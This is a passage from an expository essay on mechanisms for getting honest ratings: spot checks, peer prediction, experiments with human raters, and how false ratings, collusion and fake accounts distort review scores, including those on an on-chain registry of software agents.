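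The proof for these rules also assumes that everyone sees the low-effort signal the same way and that it splits the items evenly among the grades. The second assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, since raters could use something like the first letter of an essay's title. A more important assumption is that rewards cost the organizer nothing, which suits course marks better than money.

Both uses of trusted evaluations require many more checks when a signal that takes little effort is fairly accurate. If length matches the assistant's verdict 70 percent of the time, a student who goes by length earns 2 from each check on average, and the flat scheme has to check 83 percent of essays instead of 31 percent. Above 72 percent, reading wouldn't be worthwhile with these payments even if every essay were checked. Gao and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that a student who expects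 a check would rather read. They also mention that they used a flat scheme in a large class over three years and found that it worked well.

### Whether raters would settle on the same cue

The comparison sets a high standard for peer prediction, since it requires honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium or the length equilibrium to disappear. Supporters can reply that a class needs less than this. In the essay example, a student whose classmates are all honest earns 2.2, after subtracting effort, by reading and nothing by rating by length. Honesty is therefore already an equilibrium without checks, and the assistants would waste their work checking students who were going to be honest anyway.

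Students also have a reason to go by length only if they expect enough others to do so. If a share $x$ of the class goes by length and the rest are honest, going by length earns $5x$ and reading earns $3.2(1-x)-1$, so length earns more only when $x$ is above 27 percent. The gain also depends on how many students choose the same cue. If the class splits evenly among three unrelated cues, such as length, spelling and the number of references, each student earns about 1.67, less than the 2.2 that each earns in an honest class after effort. With two cues, each earns 2.5, which is more than in an honest class.

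*Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020), a summary of a 2019 journal article, notes that a large class may be unlikely to agree on one superficial feature, but that students could combine several features and still reach similar estimates. This is a good answer because students wouldn't have to plan anything. Each could skim a few sentences and grade on a general impression, and the grades would tend to match.

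Supporters can also argue that honesty is the natural thing to coordinate on. Every student reads the same instruction to judge the essay's argument and knows that the others have read it too, while nobody has told them to count pages. Kong and colleagues wanted to make honesty stand out by making it the best-paid equilibrium, but an organizer can't rely on that if raters earn more by agreeing on a signal that takes less effort to check, such as page count. The organizer then has to rely on the instructions and on people's wish to be honest. Experiments on how strongly these influence raters have had mixed results.

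### Raters who learn from their pay

Raters may not think about equilibria at all, and may simply do more of whatever has paid well. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (2016), model this with an equation from evolutionary biology. If $x_k$ is the share of raters who use strategy $k$, $U_k$ is that strategy's average pay and $\bar U$ is the average pay of all raters, then

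$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=x_k\,(U_k-\bar U).$$

More raters adopt the strategies that earn more than average, and fewer use the others. An equilibrium is more believable if raters reach it from many different starting points.

In an example with two grades, paying raters simply for agreeing could lead them all to give the same grade, even when at least half of them started out honest. Miller and colleagues' method also tended to produce identical reports. Even under Jurca and Faltings's payments for near-agreement, the raters drifted to a mix in which almost everyone gave the same grade. Under the multi-item rule with two grades, they became honest from any starting mix.

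The researchers then used probabilities estimated from the same online-course assessments as the test of the multi-item rule. For each question, they started from 100 random mixes of strategies and counted how often all the raters became honest. Correlated Agreement, the version of the multi-item rule for more than two grades, did best among the rules suited to a few graders per submission.

This is good evidence that raters who learn from their pay would stop giving everything top marks under Correlated Agreement. But the simulated raters could only be honest, always give the same grade, merge neighboring grades, or grade too high or too low, so none of them could grade by length. Under the same equation, the class in the essay example becomes honest if fewer than 27 percent of students start out grading by length, but everyone ends up grading by length if more do.

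*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) shows that raters' honesty also depends on how they learn. A common standard for good learning is "no regret", which means doing about as well over time as the best single strategy would have done. This alone doesn't guarantee that raters become honest. Under Correlated Agreement, they become honest if they adjust their strategies only according to each strategy's total reward so far. But a class that had already settled on rating by length would see higher rewards for length than for reading, so raters who learn this way would have no reason to change.

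Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several payment rules using three million peer assessments from edX, an online course platform. Payments varied least under Correlated Agreement. But under every rule, effort raised graders' pay relatively little, because peers often disagreed. This strengthens the objection about superficial signals, because when honest graders agree less, it is easier to earn more by reporting a superficial cue instead.

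Simulations have not settled whether checking or peer prediction motivates raters better. Researchers have compared the two by at least three measures, with contradictory results. In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show that two of the measures are the same in certain settings and explain why the third differs. They propose describing the strength of a peer-prediction scheme by the amount of checking that would motivate raters equally well. An organizer could then weigh the scheme against the cost of that many checks.

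### Turning an impression into a yes or no

Paying readers to agree can distort their ratings even when they all read carefully. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) point out that a reader's impression of an essay is much finer than "pass" or "fail". They represent it as a number, the sum of a quality that all readers see and the reader's own error. In their main example, both parts follow a standard bell curve centered on zero. The teacher announces a threshold, and readers should pass an essay if their impression is above it.

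Suppose the rule pays for plain agreement and readers pass an essay when their impression of it is above a threshold of 0.1. A reader whose impression is 0.11 should pass the essay, but expects another reader's impression to be closer to the average. The other reader has only a 48 percent chance of passing it, so this reader does better to fail it. Once readers with slightly favorable impressions start failing essays, the threshold rises to perhaps 0.13, and the same reasoning applies to readers just above that. The threshold keeps rising until everyone fails everything. If it starts below zero, it falls until everyone passes everything. Only a threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, and the slightest error starts the threshold rising or falling.

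The multi-item rule prevents this collapse but leaves the teacher with no choice of threshold. Suppose the teacher wants to fail the weakest fifth of essays, which means a threshold of about −1.19. A reader who finds an essay borderline thinks there is a 31 percent chance that another reader will fail it, compared with 20 percent for an essay picked at random. Failing it therefore earns 0.31 − 0.20 = 0.11 on average, while passing it loses 0.11. Readers begin to fail essays slightly above the threshold, and the threshold rises until it reaches zero, where they fail half of all essays. In this example, the three-rater Bayesian Truth Serum and Kong's determinant rule also end up at a threshold of zero.

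This distortion is milder than that from grading by length, since the grades still partly reflect quality. But a course in which most work deserves to pass would fail half of it. The result depends partly on essay quality following a bell curve. If essays instead fall into three distinct groups and readers make small errors, two thresholds are stable, one between each pair of neighboring groups.

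Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for a finer grade than the teacher needs. Readers choose from four grades, and the rule counts neighboring grades as a match. In the main example, the boundaries between grades then settle at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The teacher can use any of these as the pass mark, and so fail about 30, 50 or 70 percent of the essays, but still can't fail only the weakest fifth.

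The proposal doesn't deal with signals that take little effort to observe. Frongillo and colleagues acknowledge that readers could base their grades on something like an essay's first word and still earn the highest possible payments, and that this "seems impossible to fully rule out".

### Items that nobody can check

Gao and colleagues say that an organizer can virtually always get some trusted evaluations, at a cost, and suggest that review sites could hire experts to visit restaurants. This is convincing for homework, where an assistant can read the same essay as the students, but less so for matters of taste, or for a plumber's visit or a hotel stay, where an expert can't repeat the customer's experience.

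In these cases, an organizer who wants to pay for careful ratings has to rely on comparisons between raters. If the organizer can guess which cue raters might use, the organizer can correct for it. Under the multi-item rule, for example, the organizer could compare essays only with others of similar length. Students who go by length would then match as often on different essays as on the same one, and earn nothing. The same correction can work when raters copy their answers from a chatbot, if the organizer can get the chatbot's answers too.

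But raters may find a cue that the organizer hasn't thought of. For matters of taste, the correction can also penalize honesty. If viewers really prefer films by a famous director, comparing those films only with one another removes part of the reward for saying so.

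## How people behave when these rewards are offered

In the arguments so far, raters work out which strategy pays best and follow it. Real raters may not notice that they could all earn more by giving the same answer. They may dislike lying, or not understand how the system calculates their pay. Researchers have tested several schemes on people, mostly on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and the results conflict. In one large experiment, peer prediction made people less honest than a flat fee did. In several others, people worked harder or answered more accurately when their pay depended on other people's answers.

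### The candy game

The discouraging result comes from *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014). Players imagined they were children visiting a house on Halloween. The house was equally likely to be either of two kinds. M&M's made up 20 percent of the candies in one kind and 70 percent in the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player privately received a random candy from the same house and reported its type to a clown. The clown couldn't check the reports, and paid the players according to what they all claimed.

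Nearly 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers each played one game. In the peer-prediction versions, the same three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk to each other, but after each round they saw a summary of what the others had claimed. Everyone earned $1 for taking part, plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round.

In the first version, the clown compared each player's claim with one other player's. A player got $1.50 if both claimed M&M's and $1.20 if both claimed gummy bears. If the claims differed, a player got $0.30 for claiming gummy bears or $0.10 for claiming M&M's. Honesty was an equilibrium, because if the others were honest, a player with gummy bears could expect $0.90 for saying so and $0.57 for lying. But players who all claimed M&M's every time got $1.50 each, while honest players averaged $0.91.

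Many groups learned to claim M&M's regardless of their candy. The share in which everyone did so rose from 8 percent at the start to 46 percent at the end. The table compares the first version with three others and with a flat fee.

| Payment | Players | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Result by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For matching, with M&M's worth more | 3 | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% of groups all claimed M&M's, about 5% were honest |
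| For matching, with both worth the same | 3 | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of groups all claimed gummy bears, under 4% were honest |
| For near-agreement, so that someone always gains by breaking unanimity | 4 | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% of groups settled on a three-to-one split, none were honest |
| For near-agreement, with very low pay for unanimity | 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% of groups all claimed M&M's, none were honest |
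| Flat fee | 1 | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

The second version gave players no financial reason to prefer one candy over another, but they still coordinated. Slightly more than half of all candies were gummy bears, and some players said afterward that they settled on gummy bears because they had noticed this.

The two near-agreement versions used the kind of payment Jurca and Faltings designed to make unanimous reports unattractive. The payments did discourage unanimous reports, but they didn't make players honest. In the third version, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random guessing, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the payments rewarded. In the fourth, players earned an average of $0.57, more than the $0.50 they would have earned if they had all been honest.

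The share of honest groups exaggerates the problem, because one dishonest player disqualifies a group. If two-thirds of players were honest, only 20 percent of random groups of four would be entirely honest. Comparing individual players is fairer, and the difference is still very large. Between 15 and 20 percent were honest throughout in the first, third and fourth versions, compared with about 67 percent of those on a flat fee.

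Another weakness of the comparison is that players on the flat fee played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so payment was not the only difference between the groups. A flat-fee group whose members could see each other's claims would have shown how much of the difference in behavior came from the payments. Seeing the claims probably doesn't explain most of it, though, since players on a flat fee had nothing to gain by coordinating.

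Honesty also took no effort in this game. Players saw their candy on the screen and only had to report it, whereas a customer has to try the blender and a student has to read the essay before rating it. The instructions told players they could claim either candy and avoided words such as "lying" and "cheating", because Mechanical Turk workers often expect punishment for misbehavior. Gao, Mao and colleagues think that players on a flat fee were honest because honesty was easiest. They conclude that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks in which honesty takes much more effort than strategic behavior.

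### Tasks that take work

In *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) tested a scheme on people who had to work for their information. In each of ten tasks, 210 students on Prolific saw two boxes of yellow and blue balls and guessed which box a coin flip had selected. Before guessing, they could count the zeros in a grid of digits. If they counted correctly, they saw one ball from the selected box.

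One group received a flat £3.25. A second group also won 20p for each correct guess and lost 20p for each wrong one. The third group bet on one another's guesses. Suppose 60 percent of the balls in the two boxes are yellow. If 82 percent of the other participants choose the box with more yellow balls, anyone who chooses it wins 82 − 60 = 22p, and anyone who chooses the other box loses 22p. A participant who sees a yellow ball should expect more people than usual to see one, and so should bet on the box with more yellow balls.

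People did the counting in a larger share of tasks when they were rewarded for correct guesses than when they received the flat fee, a difference of 23 percentage points. Peer betting raised the share by 14 to 16 points, or nearly two-thirds as much, without using the right answers. This ratio is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence interval for peer betting runs from about 5 to 27 points.

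People who had seen a ball usually guessed accordingly in all three groups, even the one paid a flat fee. The payments therefore seem to have worked by getting more people to look, rather than by making those who looked more honest. Peer betting may have had a smaller effect than rewards for accuracy because people who don't look reduce the winnings of those who do. If a third of participants don't look and guess in line with the advance odds, the final share moves only two-thirds as far from those odds, and everyone who looks can expect to win a third less.

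Rewards based on comparisons with other raters can also correct a shared bias. In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014), Faltings, Pu and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct number was 34, and the average answer was off by about 1. When the researchers told workers that such images contained 60 devices on average, the error rose to 5.6. Collecting more answers wouldn't have helped, because everyone had read the same hint. A bonus based on the peer truth serum, which pays more for agreeing on an answer that seems unlikely beforehand, corrected the bias and improved accuracy by up to 80 percent.

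The hint in this experiment resembles an essay's length, since all workers could see it and use it to avoid counting. The result is therefore some evidence that payments can keep raters from relying on an easy signal. But the researchers had planted the hint and knew which answers it favored, while a teacher may not know what students are basing their ratings on.

Simple rewards for agreement have worked when no answer was much more likely in advance than the others. Faltings and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Huang and Fu in which workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 words. A bonus for matching one randomly chosen worker improved accuracy more than a bonus based on known correct answers. They also describe a 2011 study by Harris in which workers rated how well résumés fit a job. Comparing their ratings with a human resources expert's improved accuracy, and bonuses for agreeing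 worked better than penalties for disagreeing.

In an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2021), which Lehmann reviews, 1,284 people on Prolific made forecasts in ten tasks. One group received no reward for accuracy, and another earned money under a proper scoring rule that compared their forecasts with real outcomes. The researchers told a third group that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. This third group was significantly more accurate than the group with no reward. It was slightly less accurate than the group scored on real outcomes, but the difference could be due to chance. The two paid groups spent about the same amount of time on the questions and consulted about the same number of sources.

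Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring for two groups that predict each other. But the participants in this experiment predicted a separate team of experts, so they couldn't benefit by coordinating with one another. They may also have assumed that the experts would be close to the truth. The result therefore supports using trusted evaluations at least as much as it supports peer prediction.

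The payments have had smaller effects in settings closer to everyday use. Lehmann describes two trials of the peer truth serum, one with students grading each other in a real class and one with online workers reporting on themselves. Both showed a slight but statistically significant improvement in data quality.

### Telling people that honesty pays

Most experiments on the Bayesian Truth Serum didn't explain the scoring to participants. Prelec had suggested simply assuring people that they would earn the most by being honest. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that these experiments mainly test the effect of the assurance. If people believe it, they will behave the same way whether or not anyone calculates a score.

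In one of five experiments by Weaver and Prelec (2013), people decided how much of their earnings to donate. Those making real donations gave 44 percent, while those asked only what they would give said 77 percent. When the researchers told people answering the hypothetical question that honesty would pay, the figure fell to 47 percent, eliminating about nine-tenths of the exaggeration.

Weaver and Prelec also asked people which names and terms they recognized from a list that included made-up ones. People claimed to recognize fewer made-up items when told that honesty would pay. In some versions, the researchers gave people a reason to lie by paying a small amount for every item they claimed to recognize. These payments sharply increased false claims when people had not been told that honesty would pay, but hardly increased them when they had.

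The announcement doesn't always work so well. In a 2010 experiment by Barrage and Lee, students voted on whether their group should donate to a public cause. 40 percent voted in favor when the donations were real, and 81 percent did when the vote was hypothetical. Telling students in a hypothetical vote that honesty would pay lowered the figure to 66 percent, removing only about a third of the exaggeration. Warning them that people tend to exaggerate in hypothetical votes worked equally well. In a 2022 study of survey answers about health, well-being and language skills, Baillon and other colleagues found no difference between people who received the announcement and people on a flat fee. The announcement did make people slightly less likely to accept an answer that the survey had already selected.

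*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared many ways of motivating online workers to classify a website's content. These included moral appeals, a warning that someone would review the answers, team rewards, and bonuses or penalties based on accuracy or agreement. The researchers' summary, quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), names two "clear front-runners": a Bayesian Truth Serum condition and a financial penalty for disagreeing with other workers. Social and psychological appeals had no measurable effect.

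The Bayesian Truth Serum condition was again an announcement, and it improved accuracy more than an actual reward for accuracy did. One possible reason is that the two best conditions both made workers think about how other people would answer, which may have led them to judge more objectively. The main analysis had 14 conditions and 1,233 observations, so a few conditions could look good by chance, but Lehmann describes the announcement's advantage as highly significant.

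A website could also tell raters, at almost no cost, that honesty earns the most, but this may not be true. Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, honest people can expect to earn the most only if others are honest too and the method's assumptions about people's beliefs hold. Lehmann cites a study in which honesty did not maximize participants' rewards. Regular raters could discover this and stop believing the site. Lehmann thinks researchers have given too little attention to the ethics of the method.

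### Whether the payments add anything

A 2017 experiment by Frank and colleagues tested the effect of announcing a reward for honesty separately from the effect of showing people their scores. People flipped coins and rolled dice at home and reported the results, earning more for heads and high numbers. The researchers told some of them that an algorithm could detect truthful answers and that the top third would earn a 50-cent bonus. These people exaggerated less. Showing them their scores after each answer made little further difference.

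Scores alone did seem to encourage honesty in another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments. Participants heard nothing about honesty but saw their scores after each question. They claimed to recognize fewer made-up names as the survey went on, which suggests they learned from the scores that false claims weren't rewarded.

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee offer stronger evidence, because they explained the payments in full and never said that honesty was the best strategy. In a second study, in October and November 2020, they asked students in the UK whether they had recently been in each of eight situations that official Covid-19 guidance advised against, such as standing less than two meters from someone in a queue. Under peer betting, students could see what share had answered "true" the week before. They won money for answering "true" if that share rose, or "false" if it fell.

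In the two weeks that compared payments, 642 students took part. In the first week, students paid by peer betting were about 10 percentage points more likely than those paid a flat fee to answer "true" to questions about whether something had happened at least once. In the second week, they were 8 or 9 points more likely. Another group received a flat fee and also saw the previous week's figures. They answered about the same as the ordinary flat-fee group, so the figures alone don't explain the increase. Students paid by peer betting were not clearly more likely to answer "true" to questions about whether something had happened at least twice.

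Nobody could check the answers, so the study assumes that more admissions mean more honesty. This is plausible, because people tend to hide behavior that others disapprove of. But the first week's bets used figures from an earlier flat-fee survey, so students who expected people to admit more under the new payments could have won money by answering "true" whatever they had done. This was less of a problem in the second week, when the figures came from students who had also been betting.

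However, Lehmann reports that people in this study said they understood the survey less well under peer betting. In a separate 2025 experiment, a very similar scheme called a Bayesian market made people no more truthful than a flat fee did. Lehmann considers the evidence for all these schemes limited and generally weak, and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business.

### Paying people to rate, or slowing them down

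A site can also pay people for submitting a rating, whatever score they give. *Incentivizing free riders improves collective intelligence in social dilemmas* (Tchernichovski, Frey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in an online game. Players earned real money by collecting coins on islands, and they traveled between the islands by ferry. On each trip they chose between two ferries and could see the average rating of each. A faster ferry left more time for collecting coins. Rating a ferry helped other players choose but earned the rater nothing.

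In a game where players could rate ferries, they did so 35 percent of the time without pay and 70 percent of the time when they received a small bonus for each rating. The people who rated more often because of the bonus were also better raters. The ferries' actual speed explained 44 percent of the variation in their ratings, compared with 20 percent for people whom the bonus didn't influence. In a simpler version of the game, those shares were 65 and 31 percent.

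When the researchers removed the bonus halfway through, the people who had responded to it submitted far fewer ratings, but their accuracy didn't change significantly. The bonus therefore seems to have changed who rated rather than how carefully they rated. In the researchers' simulation, a newcomer who chose ferries by their ratings needed about 80 turns' worth of ratings to reach a given level of success when players received the bonus, and more than 500 when they didn't.

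This differs from what happened on Steam, where players who reviewed after a prompt reacted less to changes in a game than those who reviewed unprompted. *Ratings & Reciprocity* (Johnen and Ng, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect the Steam result. In its model, customers leave good ratings to return a favor to the seller, and paying or reminding people to rate brings in more ratings, but less informative ones. This effect couldn't appear in the ferry game because the ferries had no owners for players to thank. Paying for ratings may work better for impersonal services than for services like plumbing, where the customer meets the seller.

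An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, described in Princeton University's *Yelp ratings get better when they cost something* (2019), tried to improve ratings by making extreme ones slower to give. Players again collected coins for money and crossed lakes by ferry. Each crossing took between 2 and 40 seconds, and players had to rate the ferry from 0 to 100 before they could continue. In one version they could click on any score, while in the other they moved a slider that became slower the farther they pushed it from the average. The game lasted only 15 minutes, so giving an extreme rating with the slider used up time they could have spent earning money.

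The slider produced more reliable average ratings than the click. The researchers think this is because people will spend the extra seconds the slider takes only if they feel strongly about the service. But the slider also pulls careless ratings toward the average, which could make the results more reliable even if nobody became more honest.

Dalton Conley, one of the researchers, concluded that sites shouldn't make rating as easy as possible or force everyone to rate. The experiment supports only the first recommendation, because everyone had to rate in both versions. The later experiment, which Conley also worked on, suggests that a site can gain a lot from people who wouldn't otherwise rate. A few seconds' delay is unlikely to stop someone who wants to damage a rival.

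### Why the results conflict

Effort explains much of the difference between the candy game and the favorable experiments. In the box experiment, most people who looked at a ball reported it honestly whatever their pay, so the payments helped by making more people look. In the candy game, everyone already knew which candy they had, so the payments could only give them a reason to lie.

But effort can't be the whole explanation, because grading took real work in the CrowdGrader class and students still ended up giving everyone top marks. In both that class and the candy game, the same people took part over many rounds and could see how their reports compared with those of others. Participants in the box experiment and the Covid survey took part once, among strangers, and couldn't know how the others had answered until it was over. When a group has time to find an uninformative equilibrium,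 the effort of rating honestly gives people another reason to stay in it.

Repetition helped the candy players coordinate, but many were dishonest from the start. In the first version, about a third claimed M&M's in every round, and only 16 percent started out honest. The payment table was apparently enough to make them think strategically. Repetition can also help when people learn only from their own scores, as in Weaver and Prelec's recognition experiment.

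The number of possible answers probably matters less. Matching by chance is easier when there are only two. If three people each pick an answer at random and stick to it, they all match a quarter of the time with two answers and less than 1 percent of the time with eleven. But the box experiment also had only two answers, and the CrowdGrader students had a whole grading scale and still converged on the top mark, an obvious choice.

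What people knew about the payments also doesn't explain why some results were good and others bad. Participants in both the candy game and peer betting received a full explanation of the payments, without a recommendation to be honest. A more important difference may be that the candy game's first two versions openly offered $1.50 for matching, whereas peer betting cancels all bets if everyone gives the same answer. But people can still profit under that rule if almost everyone gives the same answer. If the advance figure is 60 percent and 99 out of 100 people choose the favored answer, the bets stand and each of the 99 wins 39p. People who played repeatedly might discover this, but the experiments gave them no chance to.

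None of these experiments varied only the effort required or only the number of rounds, so this explanation relies on comparing very different tasks. It suggests that paying for agreement is safest when strangers do a laborious task once, and riskiest when a small group works together for months. The candy game didn't test the multi-item rule, which pays nothing for giving the same answer every time. That rule might do better in a class, but the near-agreement versions suggest that removing the reward for unanimity doesn't necessarily make people honest.

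## What raters with a stake, groups and fake accounts can still do

Participants in these experiments could earn only what the researchers paid them. The hotel owner with a rival across the street has more at stake. Most of the guarantees described so far don't cover such a rater, because they assume that raters care only about the reward or, for the median, only about bringing the score close to the one they want.

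### A rater who gains from a higher score

A simple calculation illustrates what an outside stake changes. Suppose a rater gains $B$ for every point by which the average of $n$ ratings rises. Exaggerating by $d$ points raises the average by $d/n$. The site checks the rating with probability $p$, and a check costs the rater $cd^2$. The rater's expected profit is

$$\frac{Bd}{n}-pcd^2,$$

which is highest when

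$$d=\frac{B}{2npc}.$$

With $B=10$, $n=20$, $p=0.1$ and $c=0.5$, the rater gains most by exaggerating by 5 points, such as by giving a 10 to an item that deserves a 5 on a ten-point scale. This raises the average by 0.25, which is worth 2.50 to the rater, while the expected penalty is 1.25. To reduce the exaggeration to one point, the site would have to check half of all ratings or make the penalty five times as large.

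More checks never remove the exaggeration completely, because a squared penalty is almost zero for a small exaggeration. More ratings help, since with 200 of them the rater's best exaggeration is only half a point. But a point on a popular product's score is probably worth more too, and if $B$ grows in proportion to $n$, the extra ratings make no difference. New items are the most exposed, because with three ratings the formula gives an exaggeration of 33 points, so the rater goes to the end of the scale.

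Payments for honesty also have to outweigh whatever someone else offers for a dishonest rating. If Miller and colleagues' payments in the blender example are scaled up to cover a dollar's worth of effort, a buyer with a bad experience loses about $2.90 on average by reporting a good one. A seller who offers $3 for praise can therefore outbid the site. Matching a $10 bribe would cost the site about $89 per honest rating. The site would also have to pay every rater, while the seller pays only for the ratings they want.

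Suppose one person controls four of the 20 accounts in the first example. The trade-off is the same for each account, so the owner exaggerates by 5 points on each. The average rises by a full point, and the owner's profit rises from 1.25 to 5. The owner could instead spread the original 5-point exaggeration over the four accounts, at 1.25 points each. The average would still rise by 0.25, but the total expected penalty would fall from 1.25 to about 0.31, and the ratings would look more like honest disagreement. If the owner can avoid the penalty by abandoning an account, checks don't deter exaggeration at all.

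### How many false ratings it takes

Suppose an item has $n$ honest ratings with an average of $m$, and an attacker adds $k$ ratings at the top of the scale, $M$. The new average is $(nm+kM)/(n+k)$. Setting this equal to a target $t$ and solving for $k$ gives

$$k=\frac{n(t-m)}{M-t}.$$

Lowering a good score takes far fewer false ratings than raising it by the same amount. If 100 ratings average 4 stars out of 5, it takes 100 false five-star ratings to raise the average to 4.5, but only 20 false one-star ratings to lower it to 3.5.

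An attacker needs about half of all the ratings to set the median to any chosen value regardless of the honest ratings. Moving the median by one step can take far fewer. Suppose that of 100 honest raters, 40 give five stars, 30 give four, 15 give three, 5 give two and 10 give one. The table shows what happens to three possible scores when an attacker adds ratings.

| Added ratings | Average | Median | Most common rating |
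|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 4 | 5 |
| 21 with five stars | 4.05 | 5 | 5 |
| 31 with one star | 3.18 | 4 | 1 |
| 81 with one star | 2.57 | 1 | 1 |

The median doesn't change with 31 one-star ratings, which lower the average by two-thirds of a star. But 21 five-star ratings raise the average by only 0.2 stars and the median by a whole star, because many honest ratings were already just above the middle. On a coarse scale, the median's advantage therefore depends on how the honest ratings are spread and whether the attacker is trying to raise or lower the score.

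Xie and Lui (2018), in *Mathematical Modeling of Product Rating*, favor publishing the most common rating. In their example, 71 percent of honest raters give two stars. Attackers then need to submit about 38 percent of all ratings to make one star the most common, or 41 percent to make it five stars. In the table, where honest raters agree less, 24 percent is enough to change the result from five stars to one.

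They also argue that this rule needs fewer honest ratings than the average, because their formulas give 77 ratings for the rule and 716 for the average. These formulas are very cautious. A direct calculation for the same example shows that three ratings are enough for an 80 percent chance that the most common rating is right, and five for an 80 percent chance that the average is within half a star.

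### Ratings that cost less than a cent

The formula for the average matters most where ratings are few and anyone can add more, as in a new registry of software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks and can pay one another. The registry follows the ERC-8004 standard and runs on public blockchains, shared records that no single company controls. Anyone except an agent's registered owner and operators can rate it, without proving they have used it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the roughly 155,000 ratings on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

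The registry's software summarizes ratings with a plain average and accepts almost any number as a rating, so a single rating can produce any score. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have reduced the average to zero.

Limiting ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 would stop this attack, but attackers could still raise an agent's average by adding top ratings. The median agent needed one more top rating to reach an average of 90, and between 68 and 88 percent of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer. Submitting a rating typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains, Base and BNB Smart Chain.

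These numbers are so low partly because rated agents average only two to seven ratings each. For the same reason, switching to a median, one of Xiong and colleagues' recommendations, would not help much by itself. An average rated agent on Base has about four ratings, so five false ones, which would cost less than two cents in total, would form a majority.

Many of the existing ratings look coordinated. Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent money to each reviewer and flagged reviewers who shared a source. Between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers were flagged, depending on the blockchain. On Base, 87 percent of rated agents had ratings only from flagged reviewers. The test may also link strangers, such as customers who received their first coins from the same exchange.

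The flagged ratings don't look like simple self-promotion either. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues think the pattern fits automated rating software better than independent reviewers. There is also little money to gain so far. On Base, the median agent in their payment data had received 70 cents in total, though that is about 259 times the cost of a rating.

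### Groups and payment by comparison

Paying raters by comparing their reports works against a single liar because the other raters are honest. It can fail when many of the others belong to the same group. In the earlier plumber example, agreeing on "good" pays $1.54 and agreeing on "bad" pays $2.62, while honest clients average about $1.40. Suppose a group of a rival's friends always says "bad", and each member has a probability $g$ of being compared with another member. A quarter of honest clients report bad work, so each member earns an average of

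$$2.62\,\big[g+0.25(1-g)\big].$$

This is more than $1.40 once $g$ exceeds 38 percent. The group needs that share only of the reports on this one plumber, so a handful of people may be enough even on a large site.

A group that always says "good" needs a share of about 65 percent before it earns more than honest clients. But a smaller group loses at most 25 cents per report on average, because lying costs a member a dollar only after bad work, which happens a quarter of the time. A plumber who wants the praise can easily reimburse that loss.

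Fake accounts make coordination even easier, because their owner doesn't have to persuade anyone. Under the multi-item rule, someone with two accounts can toss a coin for each blender and report the result from both. If the site compares the two accounts with each other, each earns 0.5, the same as classmates who all grade by essay length, while an honest buyer earns 0.08. The rewards give people a reason to open fake accounts even if they don't care about the score.

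Jurca and Faltings show that honest raters outside a colluding group can restore the group's incentive to report honestly, even if the site doesn't know who the honest raters are. If most raters are honest and the colluders can't pay one another, some payments make honesty a dominant strategy for each colluder. With only one honest rater, honesty can still be the only equilibrium. Even when one person owns all the other accounts, some payments let that person earn the most in total by reporting honestly from every account. But if all the raters collude and can share their earnings, no payments can give them an incentive to be honest.

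These results are stronger than the coin-toss example might suggest, but they require payments designed to deter collusion, and they assume that colluders care only about those payments. A seller who owns the accounts may accept a loss on each report as a marketing expense.

### Making false ratings cost more

A site that can't identify false ratings can still make them harder to post. A simple way is to count only one rating per account for each item. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. But how well this limit works depends on how hard it is to open another account, so Xiong and colleagues recommend also limiting the combined influence of accounts funded from the same source.

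Another recommendation is to require a deposit that raters lose if someone successfully disputes their rating. If raising an average takes 100 false ratings, each with a $10 deposit and a 20 percent chance of losing it, the attack costs $200 on average. If the dispute process wrongly rejects 1 percent of honest ratings, honest raters lose only 10 cents per rating on average. The bigger drawback is that many satisfied customers won't put down money to leave a rating, so the score may reflect an even smaller and less typical group.

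A site could also treat ratings as investments. Suppose a rating costs $10, the site will buy it back for $9, and the score is the average of all ratings that people currently hold. When someone buys a rating above the current score, the $1 difference goes to earlier buyers who also rated above it. When someone buys a rating below the score, the $1 goes to earlier buyers who rated below it. A customer who sees that a score is too low can buy a higher rating and profit if later customers agree.

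If 100 honest raters hold one-star ratings, an attacker needs 300 five-star ratings, or $3,000, to raise the score to 4. After selling those ratings, the attacker has lost only about a dollar, because they own all the ratings above the score and so get back every $1 difference except the first. The score falls back when they sell, so the main cost is having the money tied up for as long as they want the higher score. Traders who care only about profit might join in if they expect more five-star ratings to follow.

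Proof of purchase protects better against dishonest ratings from rivals than from sellers rating their own products. A hotel owner who wants to give a competitor ten bad ratings has to pay that competitor for ten stays. A seller who pays people to buy the seller's own product gets the purchase price back, minus the site's commission and the cost of the goods. The owner of a software agent can do this even more cheaply by paying the agent from a new account.

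### Bought reviews on Amazon

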